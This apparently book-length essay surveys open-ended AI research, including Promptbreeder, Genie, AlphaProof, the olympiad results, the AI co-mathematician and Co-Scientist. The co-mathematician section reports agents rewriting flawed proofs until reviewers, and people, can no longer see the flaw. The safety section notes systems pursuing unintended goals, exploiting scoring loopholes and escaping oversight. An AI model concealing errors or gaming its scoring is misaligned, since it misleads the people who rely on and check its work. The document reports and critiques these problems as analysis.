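A sense of what people find interesting is a weaker guide than the rules of Go. A model that learned it from past work could overlook an idea that seems odd by those standards, and interesting ideas may still be useless. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system exploring all of mathematics could get lost in obscure theorems. Their position paper reports no new experiments. Its examples are either open-ended in a narrow field or general but not open-ended, and nobody has yet shown that combining open-endedness with generality leads to superintelligence.

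### Promptbreeder

In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) tested one small form of self-improvement. A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, and its wording can greatly affect the answers. Promptbreeder uses evolutionary search to find better prompts, and it also evolves the instructions it uses to change them.

It works with three kinds of text. A task-prompt P comes before the question, for example to tell the model how to approach a maths problem. A mutation-prompt M tells the model how to rewrite P. One of these reads, in part, "DON'T use any of the words in the original instruction there's a good chap". A hyper-mutation prompt H tells the model how to rewrite M. The two rewriting steps are

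P′ = LLM(M + P)
M′ = LLM(H + M)

where LLM is the language model's output and + means joining the texts.

The search keeps a population of 50 units, each with a mutation-prompt and usually two task-prompts. It pairs the units at random, scores each one on 100 questions with known answers, and replaces the loser of each pair with an altered copy of the winner. The system picks the method of alteration at random from nine options, some of which also rewrite the mutation-prompt. A run typically lasts 20 to 30 generations.

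Fernando and colleagues compared the results with those of Plan-and-Solve, a prompt that people wrote, and APE, an earlier automatic method. All the scores below come from the same Google model, PaLM 2-L, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | Plan-and-Solve (improved version) | APE | Promptbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 60.5% | 77.9% | 83.9% |
| Addition and subtraction (AddSub) | 74.4% | 72.2% | 87.8% |
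| Algebra (AQuA-RAT) | 39.4% | 45.7% | 62.2% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 73.3% | 67.3% | 85.4% |

Promptbreeder scored 89% on a test of recognising hate speech, compared with 80% for a simple hand-written prompt. Promptbreeder's prompts did not always beat older results on other models, such as the 92.2% that Plan-and-Solve reached on AddSub with a model from OpenAI.

APE's inventors had given up on refining prompts over repeated rounds because quality stopped improving after about three. Fernando and colleagues show a typical Promptbreeder run in which scores kept rising throughout, which they credit partly to methods that keep the population of prompts varied.

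There is weaker evidence that improving the improvement process itself helps. Removing any self-referential part hurt performance in nearly all cases, but the largest benefit came from rewriting the problem description before evolution began. The best prompt for school maths was little more than the word "SOLUTION", which looks more like a quirk of the model than an insight into arithmetic.

The recursion also stops early, because nothing rewrites the hyper-mutation prompt, H. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that the order in which the system applies its prompts is fixed too. The search depends on an evaluator that uses questions and answers that people supplied. Promptbreeder finds better ways to use an existing model, but it never changes the model's weights, and a better prompt for maths questions doesn't train the next model.

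### Genie's generated worlds

AdA ran short of novel tasks even with 25 billion task variations, because they all came from one hand-built system. A model that generates new worlds could give agents a much wider range of training environments. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, presented such a model in *Genie* (2024). Genie turns a photograph, sketch or description into a world that a user can play in, generating it one video frame at a time.

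Genie has 11 billion parameters and learned from internet videos without any record of which buttons the players had pressed. One part of the model compresses the video into a code. Another infers an action that could explain the change from each frame to the next. A third predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and a chosen action. The inferred actions can also help an agent learn to imitate behaviour in videos it has not seen.

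Generated worlds appeal to Hughes and colleagues as an endless supply of tasks. A training program could watch what an agent can do and generate worlds slightly beyond its ability. They note that this would also require a learned model of reward, because generated worlds, unlike chess, have no built-in score. Their reasoning about fixed datasets also applies to Genie. Its worlds come from a fixed collection of videos, so any open-endedness would have to come from the combination of agent and world.

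Genie's training data is another weakness. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024), a study by outside researchers, criticises its reliance on costly human data and on agents that explore at random. The researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train agents to explore, and reported that the resulting world models were more efficient and generalised better. Building good world models may therefore require good agents to collect the data, and those agents need good worlds to practise in.

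Google DeepMind has kept working on both. In November 2026, its website listed Genie alongside SIMA 2, an agent that learns in virtual 3D worlds.

### The safety problems

Hughes and colleagues describe several safety problems and say that solving them is a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building. A system that creates new knowledge may create something harmful. It may also pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended, or find loopholes in how it is scored. These risks grow when the system acts in the real world rather than in a simulation.

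People also have to understand what the system produces. If the artefacts become too complex, nobody can oversee them, and the system stops being open-ended for human observers because they can no longer learn from it. The definition does not prevent this, because the system could keep producing artefacts anyway. Hughes and colleagues note that an ASI with a better memory than ours might still find its own work open-ended after people could no longer follow it.

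An open-ended system is harder to steer than an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. An engineer can correct AlphaChip by changing the weights in its reward, but an open-ended system often has no clear objective to change and is unpredictable by design. Researchers do not yet know how to direct such a system without ending its open-endedness.

Other problems would arise outside the system. Hughes and colleagues worry about feedback loops like those in a stock-market flash crash, and about governments that adapt too slowly. They also warn that two systems, each open-ended on its own, could interact in a way that stops progress in both.

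### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, agree that human data won't be enough. They predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience. Silver played a central role in AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton, his former doctoral supervisor, won the Turing Award. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, reported that the text is an excerpt from the book *Designing an Intelligence* and builds on AlphaProof, the laboratory's theorem-proving system.

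In a talk about the paper, Sutton described AI systems that learn on their own through interaction and observation, according to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). The idea builds on his 2019 essay about what he called the "bitter lesson". In The Decoder's summary, he argued that the biggest advances come from machines with huge computing power and little built-in knowledge, and that researchers' attempts to add their own intuitions eventually fall behind.

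Silver and Sutton's view is in tension with the approach of Hughes and colleagues, who use human data to teach a system what is worth exploring. AlphaZero supports Silver and Sutton because it did better without human games, but it could use the rules of chess to score every attempt. An agent learning from experience in medicine or business would often wait a long time for a result and struggle to tell which action had caused it.

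Silver has since left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported in January that he was founding Ineffable Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, Silver is betting that language models alone won't reach superintelligence, and the London company was looking for investors and researchers. By September, Fortune (2026) counted it and Recursive Superintelligence among the "neolabs", young AI companies often led by veterans of older laboratories.

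### Societies of agents

Both of these approaches can produce a single, ever more capable system. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest instead that AGI may arrive through societies of agents that can do more together than any one model. Their essay, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, appeared in September 2026 through the DeepMind Institute, where Google DeepMind publishes essays on AGI. They argue that major transitions in the history of life, from multicellular organisms to human culture, were highly social, and that the next intelligence explosion will be too.

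Two of the three had made a similar case in March. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, called the idea of one giant mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". In the abstract of the version published in *Science*, they cited findings that advanced models reason more accurately when they simulate something like a discussion between several agents.

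Those findings could also support the opposite conclusion, since one model was doing the work of a group. The comparison with evolution also has a weakness, because people in a society have different experiences, whereas a thousand copies of one model share the same training and are likely to share its mistakes. Hughes and colleagues saw some promise in groups of agents, because agents that adapt to each other keep changing the problem each one faces. But they had only early evidence that debate between language models improves accuracy, and thought much more research was needed.

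A society of agents would change what oversight involves. Evans and colleagues want "institutional alignment", which MindBlog (2026) summarises as a system of lasting roles, rules, audits and opposing powers. Their model is a courtroom, where the judge, lawyers, jury and right of appeal keep one another in check. People in a human court have separate interests and can refuse to go along with each other. Designers would have to create that independence among AI agents, which is difficult if the same model plays every part.

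## 2024 to 2026: Formal mathematics as the showcase

Researchers who want to build open-ended AI need a way to score work on new problems. Mathematics offers one, because a computer can check a proof of a new theorem as reliably as it can check the result of a chess game. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof around this kind of checking and chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, to demonstrate it. A year later, the company's Olympiad entry no longer used computer-checked proofs, and in 2026 other companies' models got full marks.

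### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually write proofs in a mixture of words and symbols, and other mathematicians check them for mistakes but miss some. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, a lecture on AI and mathematics, Yang-Hui He (2026) says that some papers in the best journals are simply wrong.

In a formal proof, the author writes the statement and every step in a language such as Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013, and a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before. One example is the claim that the sum of two even numbers, m and n, is even. Lean defines a number as even if it equals some whole number added to itself.

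| Step | What is left to prove |
|---|---|
| Start | m + n is some number added to itself |
| Write m as a + a and n as b + b | (a + a) + (b + b) is some number added to itself |
| Propose a + b as that number | (a + a) + (b + b) = (a + b) + (a + b) |
| Rearrange the sums | Nothing |

If the author proposes a instead of a + b, the equation left to prove is (a + a) + (b + b) = a + a. That holds only when b is 0, so no further steps can finish the proof.

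Lean proofs can use any theorem in Mathlib, a shared library, so authors don't have to start from scratch each time. Thousands of people, many of them students at Imperial College London, spent years adding the standard undergraduate curriculum to it, finishing in 2023. Mathematicians began to take Lean more seriously in 2019, when Kevin Buzzard and two colleagues used it to define perfectoid spaces, the modern objects for which Peter Scholze won a Fields Medal.

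Lean's benefit for AI is in training. A language model that reasons in ordinary words can produce an argument that looks right but isn't, and if it trains on that argument, it learns the mistake. With Lean, a system can make any number of bad attempts and learn only from the proofs that pass Lean's checks. But people have written far less mathematics in Lean than in ordinary language, so a model has little to learn from at the start.

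### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof in July 2024, in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), and *Nature* published the method in November 2025. AlphaProof combines a language model with the AlphaZero algorithm. A list of what is left to prove replaces the chess position, each move is a proof step in Lean, and the system wins when the list is empty.

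To address the shortage of formal mathematics, the engineers fine-tuned a Gemini model (trained it further for one task) and used it to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. A problem can have many translations, and the final collection held 80 million statements, according to a press summary from Nature Asia (2025). Only the statements needed translating, since AlphaProof had to find the proofs itself. Bad translations do little harm at this stage, because a statement that has lost its original meaning is still precise and AlphaProof can practise on it.

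AlphaProof then searches for both a proof and a disproof of each statement, since many may be false. The language model trains on each proof or disproof that Lean accepts. The improved model can solve harder problems, and their solutions become new training examples. AlphaProof worked through millions of problems this way in the weeks before the 2024 Olympiad.

The system also kept training during the contest. It generated variations on each problem, tried to prove them and learned from the successes until it could prove the original. Rute (2024), writing on the Lean community's forum, passed on examples from an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind. AlphaProof might try a statement for even numbers only, or for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. Special cases are often easier, and a step that works for one may also work in general. But this method takes a lot of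 computation, because much of what the system learns helps only with that problem.

People don't have to judge proofs in this training loop. Unlike Promptbreeder, AlphaProof changes its own model's weights. The loop makes the system better at proving theorems in Lean, but this is self-improvement only in the limited sense that AlphaZero's training was.

Lean also can't help with finding the answer, which is part of many Olympiad problems. Problem 2 in 2024 asked contestants to find all pairs of numbers with a certain property. AlphaProof's formal proof shows that (1, 1) is the only pair, but not how anyone would think of it. A reader raised this in Wieser's *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a forum thread that one of AlphaProof's developers started, and then found the explanation in the *Nature* paper. Four of the six problems required an answer before a proof. The team had Gemini 1.5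 Pro, a publicly available model, write hundreds of candidate answers, using Python programs and some human-written examples. It found the right answer to all four, including Problem 5, which AlphaProof then failed to prove.

### The 2024 Olympiad

A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry. It combines a symbolic engine, which works out the consequences of the facts in a diagram, with a language model that suggests new points to add. Problem 4 asked for a proof that two angles in a complicated figure add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E that makes a right angle with two existing points, A and B. This created several pairs of similar triangles, which gave the proof. The system took 19 seconds after receiving the problem in formal language. Before the contest, AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with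 53% for the original AlphaGeometry.

AlphaProof solved two problems in algebra and one in number theory, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five students solved. Neither system solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Each problem is worth seven points, so the four solved problems earned 28 points out of 42. That was a silver-medal score, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 students won. Students can earn a few points for an incomplete argument, but Lean accepts only complete proofs, and the systems scored either seven or zero on every problem.

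The systems worked under easier conditions than the students. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while students have two sessions of four and a half hours.

Opinions differed on how much ingenuity the result showed. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who marked the solutions with Joseph Myers, said that one construction was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO* concluded that anything people would consider creative was still out of reach. In Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), the mathematician Clara Grima said that Olympiad problems need little background knowledge but a lot of ingenuity. She thought AlphaProof had shown that AI could supply the ingenuity, and that knowledge should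 be easier for a machine to acquire.

In comments published on the same page in November 2025, Ramón López de Mántaras, a Spanish AI pioneer, disagreed. He stressed that the method needed enormous computing power and experts to formalise the problems, and he saw no sign that it would extend to advanced research in the short or medium term. Within six months, AI systems were helping mathematicians with open problems, though by a different method.

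### Gemini Deep Think and the later Olympiads

In 2025, Google DeepMind entered the International Mathematical Olympiad with a general model, Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced the result on 21 July. The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, working in ordinary language and within the students' time limit, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad*. IT-Online reported that the contest's coordinators marked the answers by the criteria they use for students. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* reported that the model's preparation included a collection of worked solutions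 and some hints on how to approach Olympiad problems. OpenAI's model also scored 35.

Working without Lean avoided the translation into Lean and the days of computing, but people then had to read the proofs to check them. That is manageable for six problems a year, but it would be a great burden for a system that trained on millions of its own proofs. A user of the Lean forum asked the AlphaProof team whether the change meant that the formal approach fell short of a general model. The 2025 scores suggest that it did, at least for the contest.

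At the 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai, two Chinese companies reported the first perfect scores by AI. They were Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social network RedNote (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). According to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), both companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and had to submit solutions by a deadline without human help. Seven of the 666 students also got full marks.

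| Year | System | Score out of 42 | Gold medal from | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | Problems translated by hand; up to three days |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | Ordinary language; students' time limit |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia; Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | 29 | Problems after the students' exam; fixed deadline |

Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported perfect scores for four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) noted that he had run the test himself, using AI agents to mark the answers, and that the contest's organisers had marked only the two Chinese entries. News reports from that July listed no score for Google DeepMind.

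### The AI co-mathematician

Research mathematicians rarely receive a well-defined problem with a time limit. They read, calculate, guess, and start again when they find that the question was badly posed. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., May 2026) describes the system of that name, which Google DeepMind designed for this kind of work.

The system is a group of AI agents that use standard Gemini models. A mathematician first discusses the exact question with a project coordinator. Once the mathematician has approved a set of goals, the project coordinator assigns each one to a workstream with its own coordinator. The workstream coordinator can search the literature, have other agents write and run programs, or pass a difficult step to Deep Think. It writes up the results as a paper with notes in the margin, and reviewer agents check the paper. The workstream can finish only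 when all the reviewers approve. If they don't, the mathematician sees a warning and can offer a suggestion. The system also records its failed attempts.

None of the proofs are formal. Zheng and colleagues say that AlphaProof could be added to give more confidence in proofs that Lean's existing libraries can express, but the prototype relies on language models to check one another.

Marc Lackenby, one of the first users, tried it on a problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a long-running collection of open questions about groups. Mathematicians can describe a group by listing generators and the relations they obey. For example, one generator a with the relation a² = 1 gives a group with two elements. Without the relation, the powers of a never repeat and the group is infinite. The question was whether every finite group has at least one description in which removing any one relation makes the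 group infinite. Not every description of a finite group has this property, because if a⁴ = 1 is added to the example, removing it leaves the group finite.

The system set up one workstream to prove the claim and another to disprove it. An agent found two descriptions that lacked the property, but the workstream's coordinator recognised that this didn't settle the question, for the reason just given. A reviewer agent then noticed a method that might prove the claim. Another review caught a gap in the resulting proof. Lackenby read the rejected draft, found what he called a "really, really clever proof strategy" in it and saw how to fill the gap. The system then wrote out the full proof, which showed that the answer to the question is yes, and Lackenby generalised the result himself.

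Another user, Gergely Bérczi, asked about a set of conjectures on the coefficients in an algebraic expansion. An agent's calculations showed that one of them was false for n = 1 and n = 2, so the system changed the statement before proving it. It produced claimed proofs of two of the conjectures, which mathematicians were still checking in detail in May 2026. Semon Rezchikov got a proof of a lemma he needed. He also valued learning quickly that one idea, which might have taken him a week, was a dead end.

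These are selected successes, and Zheng and colleagues say that other users found the system less effective. They describe two ways the reviewing fails. Agents that can't repair a flawed argument sometimes rewrite it until the reviewers no longer see the flaw, which also makes it harder for people to spot. In other cases the agents and reviewers never agree, and their reasoning gets worse with each round. Neither could happen with a Lean proof, because Lean checks the proof regardless of how persuasive the argument is.

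The co-mathematician was also tested on FrontierMath, a conventional benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, then consisted of 50 problems that professors and postdocs had written as short research projects. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, so the developers didn't see them. Excluding two public examples, the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), a record. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mainly uses, had scored 19%. The 23 included three that no system had solved in Epoch's earlier tests.

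Some of the improvement may have come from extra computation. Epoch normally limits the text a model may generate on each problem, but the co-mathematician had no such limit and could work for 48 hours. The test also marked only final answers, so the score is weak evidence of the quality of the reasoning.

The record lasted a few months at most. In June 2026 Epoch replaced the set with a corrected one of 43 problems, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new set in September, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores aren't strictly comparable, and mistakes in the old set may have lowered the 48%. Still, the co-mathematician got its advantage from organising many calls to one model, and a much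 stronger model could overtake it without that organisation.

### Proofs and discoveries

Success at the Olympiad is weak evidence that AI can make discoveries. Contestants know that each problem has a solution a student can find in a few hours, which tells them a good deal about where to look. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) made this point about two Chinese models' perfect scores, and cited a recent study in which every model scored below 10% on 25 unpublished research problems. AI has since improved so fast on research-level problems that this gap may already be out of date, but the two kinds of problem test different things.

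The Kourovka problem is stronger evidence, because mathematicians didn't know the answer. Still, people had thought the question worth recording, and Lackenby completed the argument. Likewise, researchers gave AlphaEvolve 67 mathematical problems, and by May 2025 it had matched or slightly improved the best known result on 59 of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

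A formal proof would have made Lackenby's result more certain, but only if the formal statement meant what he intended, which is easy to get wrong. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 gives 0. The seemingly obvious statement that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers is therefore false in Lean, since 2 − 3 + 3 gives 3. A slip like this can also turn a hard theorem into a trivial one, and Lean will accept a proof of the trivial version, so somebody who understands the mathematics has to read the statement, even if nobody reads the proof.

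A proof also depends on its assumptions. An author who hasn't yet proved something can write "sorry" in its place and continue. Lean has a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with "sorry" currently in place of a proof, and people can rigorously prove what would follow from it. Carles Sierra, a Spanish AI researcher, told Science Media Centre Spain that inconsistent axioms would allow Lean to certify false results. Even a sound proof can stop working when the software changes. In the AlphaProof thread, a mathematician copied one of the published proofs into Lean and got an error because the developers had changed a command it used.

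AI has since taken over much of the translation that people did by hand in 2024. Yang-Hui He says that auto-formalisation, the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into Lean, began to work in earnest in 2026. In 2024 Buzzard had begun a project, funded for several years, to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, taking as given the mathematics known up to about the 1980s. News came the week before He's September 2026 lecture that Anthropic's Claude had finished the formalisation automatically. Andrew Wiles completed the original proof in the 1990s, so the achievement was in translation and checking. It would still remove one of the main objections to AlphaProof's Olympiad result, which was the amount of expert help the system needed.

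Formal proofs have also become a way to tell which of AI's mathematical claims are reliable. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. In May, Zheng and colleagues had already pointed out that a system can write a 20-page proof in minutes, while an expert may need days to check it. They thought formal methods could help with correctness, but that mathematicians would still have to understand what a new result means.

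Hassabis made a related point at a summit in Dublin that October, while discussing OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize. According to Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*, he said that much of the value of such problems lies in the mathematics people develop while solving them, and that "sometimes that new mathematics is more valuable than the solution". He added that natural science would still need experiments. He was talking about a competitor's result, but it is reasonable to judge a proof by the new mathematics it leads to, and AlphaProof does poorly by that standard. Its proofs are pages of unexplained code, correct but difficult to learn from. Lackenby's rejected draft was wrong, but it led him to a new idea and a more general theorem.

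## 2025 to 2026: The AI co-scientist and the case for faster science

Biologists have nothing like Lean to check a new hypothesis. They have to grow cells or treat patients and wait for the result, so an AI system that proposes biological ideas can't quickly learn which are right. Google's researchers tried to address this by having AI models judge one another's ideas and then testing a few of the top-rated ones in the laboratory.

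In *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*, Gottweis and Natarajan (February 2025) presented the system, which Google now calls Co-Scientist, as a virtual collaborator that would raise the "clock speed" of scientific discovery. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) give the full account in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, which *Nature* published in May 2026. On the same day, *Nature* published a paper on a second Google system, which writes scientific software and works only on problems whose solutions a computer can score.

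### Six agents and a supervisor

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal, which can be one sentence or hundreds of papers. A supervisor agent turns the goal into a queue of tasks and divides the computing among six kinds of specialised agent. In the published tests, all of them ran on Gemini 2.0 models.

The generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses. It sometimes simulates a debate between experts or looks for assumptions that would lead to a discovery if true.

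The reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It quickly discards weak ideas, searches the literature for evidence on the rest, and can break a hypothesis into separate assumptions and check each one. The search is essential for judging novelty. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the agent ideas from papers that were already public, it scored their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 on average without a web search and 2.38 with one.

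The ranking agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses compete in pairs. The proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so the system can remove duplicates and match related ideas against each other. The evolution agent writes new hypotheses by combining the leading ones, simplifying them or deliberately moving away from them. It never overwrites an old hypothesis, and each new one has to win its own matches, so a bad revision can't replace a good original.

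The meta-review agent summarises patterns in the reviews and debates, and the system adds the summary to the other agents' prompts. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a candidate drug for ALS, a disease of the nervous system. If 90% of reviews mention that the drug may not pass from the blood into the brain, the summary includes an instruction to check for this in all later reviews. The scientist can add ideas or criticism at any point, and receives a ranked list and an overview at the end.

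These feedback loops improve only the hypotheses and prompts during a run, although Gottweis and colleagues say that the loops "enable recursive self-improvement". Gemini's weights stay the same, and the system doesn't work on its successor, so it has more in common with Promptbreeder than with AI that speeds up AI research.

### What the tournament measures

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200. When hypothesis A meets hypothesis B, the expected score for A is

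E = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. After the match, A's rating changes by K(S − E). S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K controls how far one result can move a rating. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose a new hypothesis at 1,200 meets an established one at 1,400. The difference is 200, so E = 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. With K = 32, a common choice in chess (Google's value may differ), the new ratings would be:

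| Winner | New hypothesis | Established hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| New hypothesis | 1,224 | 1,376 |
| Established hypothesis | 1,192 | 1,408 |

A surprise result changes the ratings by 24 points, and the expected one by only 8. The ranking agent simulates a debate of several rounds before it picks a winner between top hypotheses, but judges lower-ranked pairs in a single comparison. The debates reduced the simpler method's bias towards whichever hypothesis came second in the prompt.

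Gottweis and colleagues ran Co-Scientist on 203 research goals and divided each run into ten equal periods. The rating of the best hypothesis and the average rating of the ten best rose over these periods, with no sign of levelling off. They present this as evidence that more computing produces better hypotheses.

The ratings can't show that by themselves. Points only pass from one hypothesis to another, so the pool's average stays at 1,200 however good or bad the ideas are. Higher ratings for later hypotheses mean that they beat earlier ones in matches judged by Gemini. If Gemini favored elaborate mechanisms, true or not, the evolution agent's elaborate versions would win, the meta-review would recommend more of the same, and later hypotheses would still get higher ratings.

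There is some evidence that the ratings track correctness. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. Those questions already have known answers, but Gottweis and colleagues also built a harder test from 200 recent biology papers, in which the system had to rediscover each paper's hypothesis with the answer filtered out of its searches. The probability that the reflection agent's reviews would score a correct idea above an incorrect one was 0.52, or 0.60 with the meta-review's help, where 0.5 is chance. These figures are for the reviews rather than the tournament, but they suggest that the models have difficulty recognising a correct new hypothesis.

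Human experts slightly preferred Co-Scientist to three ordinary models. They ranked the four systems' answers to 11 research goals from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but the average across all four systems is 2.5 when there are no ties. The experts gave its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the test was too small for reliable conclusions.

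### The leukaemia drugs

Laboratory tests provide the independent score that the tournament lacks. The first tests concerned acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat it, which can save time because doctors already know how safe those drugs are. It had 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer to consider, or about 78,000 possible pairs.

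Oncologists received the 30 top-ranked candidates for AML and chose five to test on cells grown in the laboratory. Three of the five (binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin) reduced the cells' viability. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, was effective at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar and affected a line of non-leukaemia cells only at much higher concentrations. An earlier clinical trial of binimetinib for AML had found limited benefit in heavily treated patients, and Co-Scientist suggested giving it earlier in the disease.

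The researchers then asked for drugs with no previous evidence against AML. Experts picked three from the list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. The table shows the concentration that cut cell growth by half, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | KIRA6 needed (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (non-leukaemia control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
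| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control, so a dose that stopped those cancer cells would harm the control cells first. KIRA6 showed promise, but the results did not support Co-Scientist's prediction that it would work especially well on cells with the FLT3-ITD mutation. MOLM-13, the proposal's main example of such cells, was the least sensitive line of all.

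KIRA6 isn't really a repurposed drug. Gottweis and colleagues define repurposing as finding a new use for a drug with an established safety profile, and according to Co-Scientist's own proposal, KIRA6 had never been through clinical trials.

Four of the eight single drugs worked, and the other four had little or no effect on MOLM-13 cells. Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations that might do more together than their separate effects would predict. Five did so in MOLM-13 cells and three in KG-1a cells, but only two in both. In a summary of the laboratory studies, Gottweis and colleagues nevertheless wrote that experiments had verified all of Co-Scientist's hypotheses.

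Nine cancer and blood specialists at one institution reviewed a further 78 drug proposals, which Co-Scientist had written in the format of an American grant application, and rated most of them favourably. Another doctor had already removed the proposals that seemed implausible, so the ratings do not cover Co-Scientist's raw output.

A success rate of four in eight is hard to judge without knowing how many drugs would have passed if oncologists had chosen them unaided. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on how far claims about AI in science should go, concludes that such results justify saying the candidates received "in vitro support in expert-guided settings". In vitro means in cells outside the body. Gottweis and colleagues accept much of this, and warn that a drug may fail in patients because it doesn't reach the right tissue, causes side effects or meets resistance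 from the tumour's surroundings.

### Liver fibrosis and a bacterial puzzle

The second test was on liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Co-Scientist looked for targets among the proteins that control which genes are active without changing the DNA. Experts chose three of its top-ranked targets, and the system identified drugs that act on them. Researchers at Stanford University tested the drugs on organoids, tiny liver-like tissues grown from human cells. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced fibrosis significantly without poisoning the cells. One of these drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the United States as a cancer treatment.

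In the third test, Co-Scientist had to explain how the same stretches of DNA, known as cf-PICIs, end up in very different species of bacteria. A group at Imperial College London had already worked out the answer but not yet published it. cf-PICIs can make their own protein shell and spread to other bacteria, sometimes with genes for antibiotic resistance.

After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was that the elements use tails from many different phages, which was also the Imperial group's main finding. A phage's tail attaches to a bacterium, so a shell that can take different tails can enter different species. *Cell* later published the group's experiments and a paper on the comparison with Co-Scientist.

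The finding was unpublished, but Co-Scientist searches the web, and if the group's earlier papers already contained much of the answer, the remaining step may have been small. In its defence, the system is meant to combine published clues, and scientists can have all the clues and still miss the conclusion. Gottweis and colleagues present the result as a success at synthesising complex information. A stricter test would repeat the run without the group's earlier papers. Gottweis and colleagues filtered out the answers in this way for their benchmark of 200 biology papers, where the best ideas averaged 5.6 out of 10 for quality even after the evolution agent had improved them. The question also helped, because the Imperial group already knew that it had an answer.

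Outsiders would have difficulty repeating any of this because Google has published Co-Scientist's prompts and an outline of its logic but has kept the code private. The leaders of the Stanford and Imperial work are also co-authors of the Co-Scientist paper, so their results are not fully independent checks. The closest outside support for the general approach is Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse that suggests experiments in biology, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses. Its paper appeared in *Nature* on the same day as Google's, and according to Nature Asia, both teams stressed that a scientist would always be involved.

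### Software with a score

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes the second Google system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which avoids the problem of judging hypotheses by working only on tasks where a computer can score the result. As in FunSearch, a language model writes new versions of earlier programs and the computer scores them, but ERA's model also receives research ideas, such as summaries of published papers.

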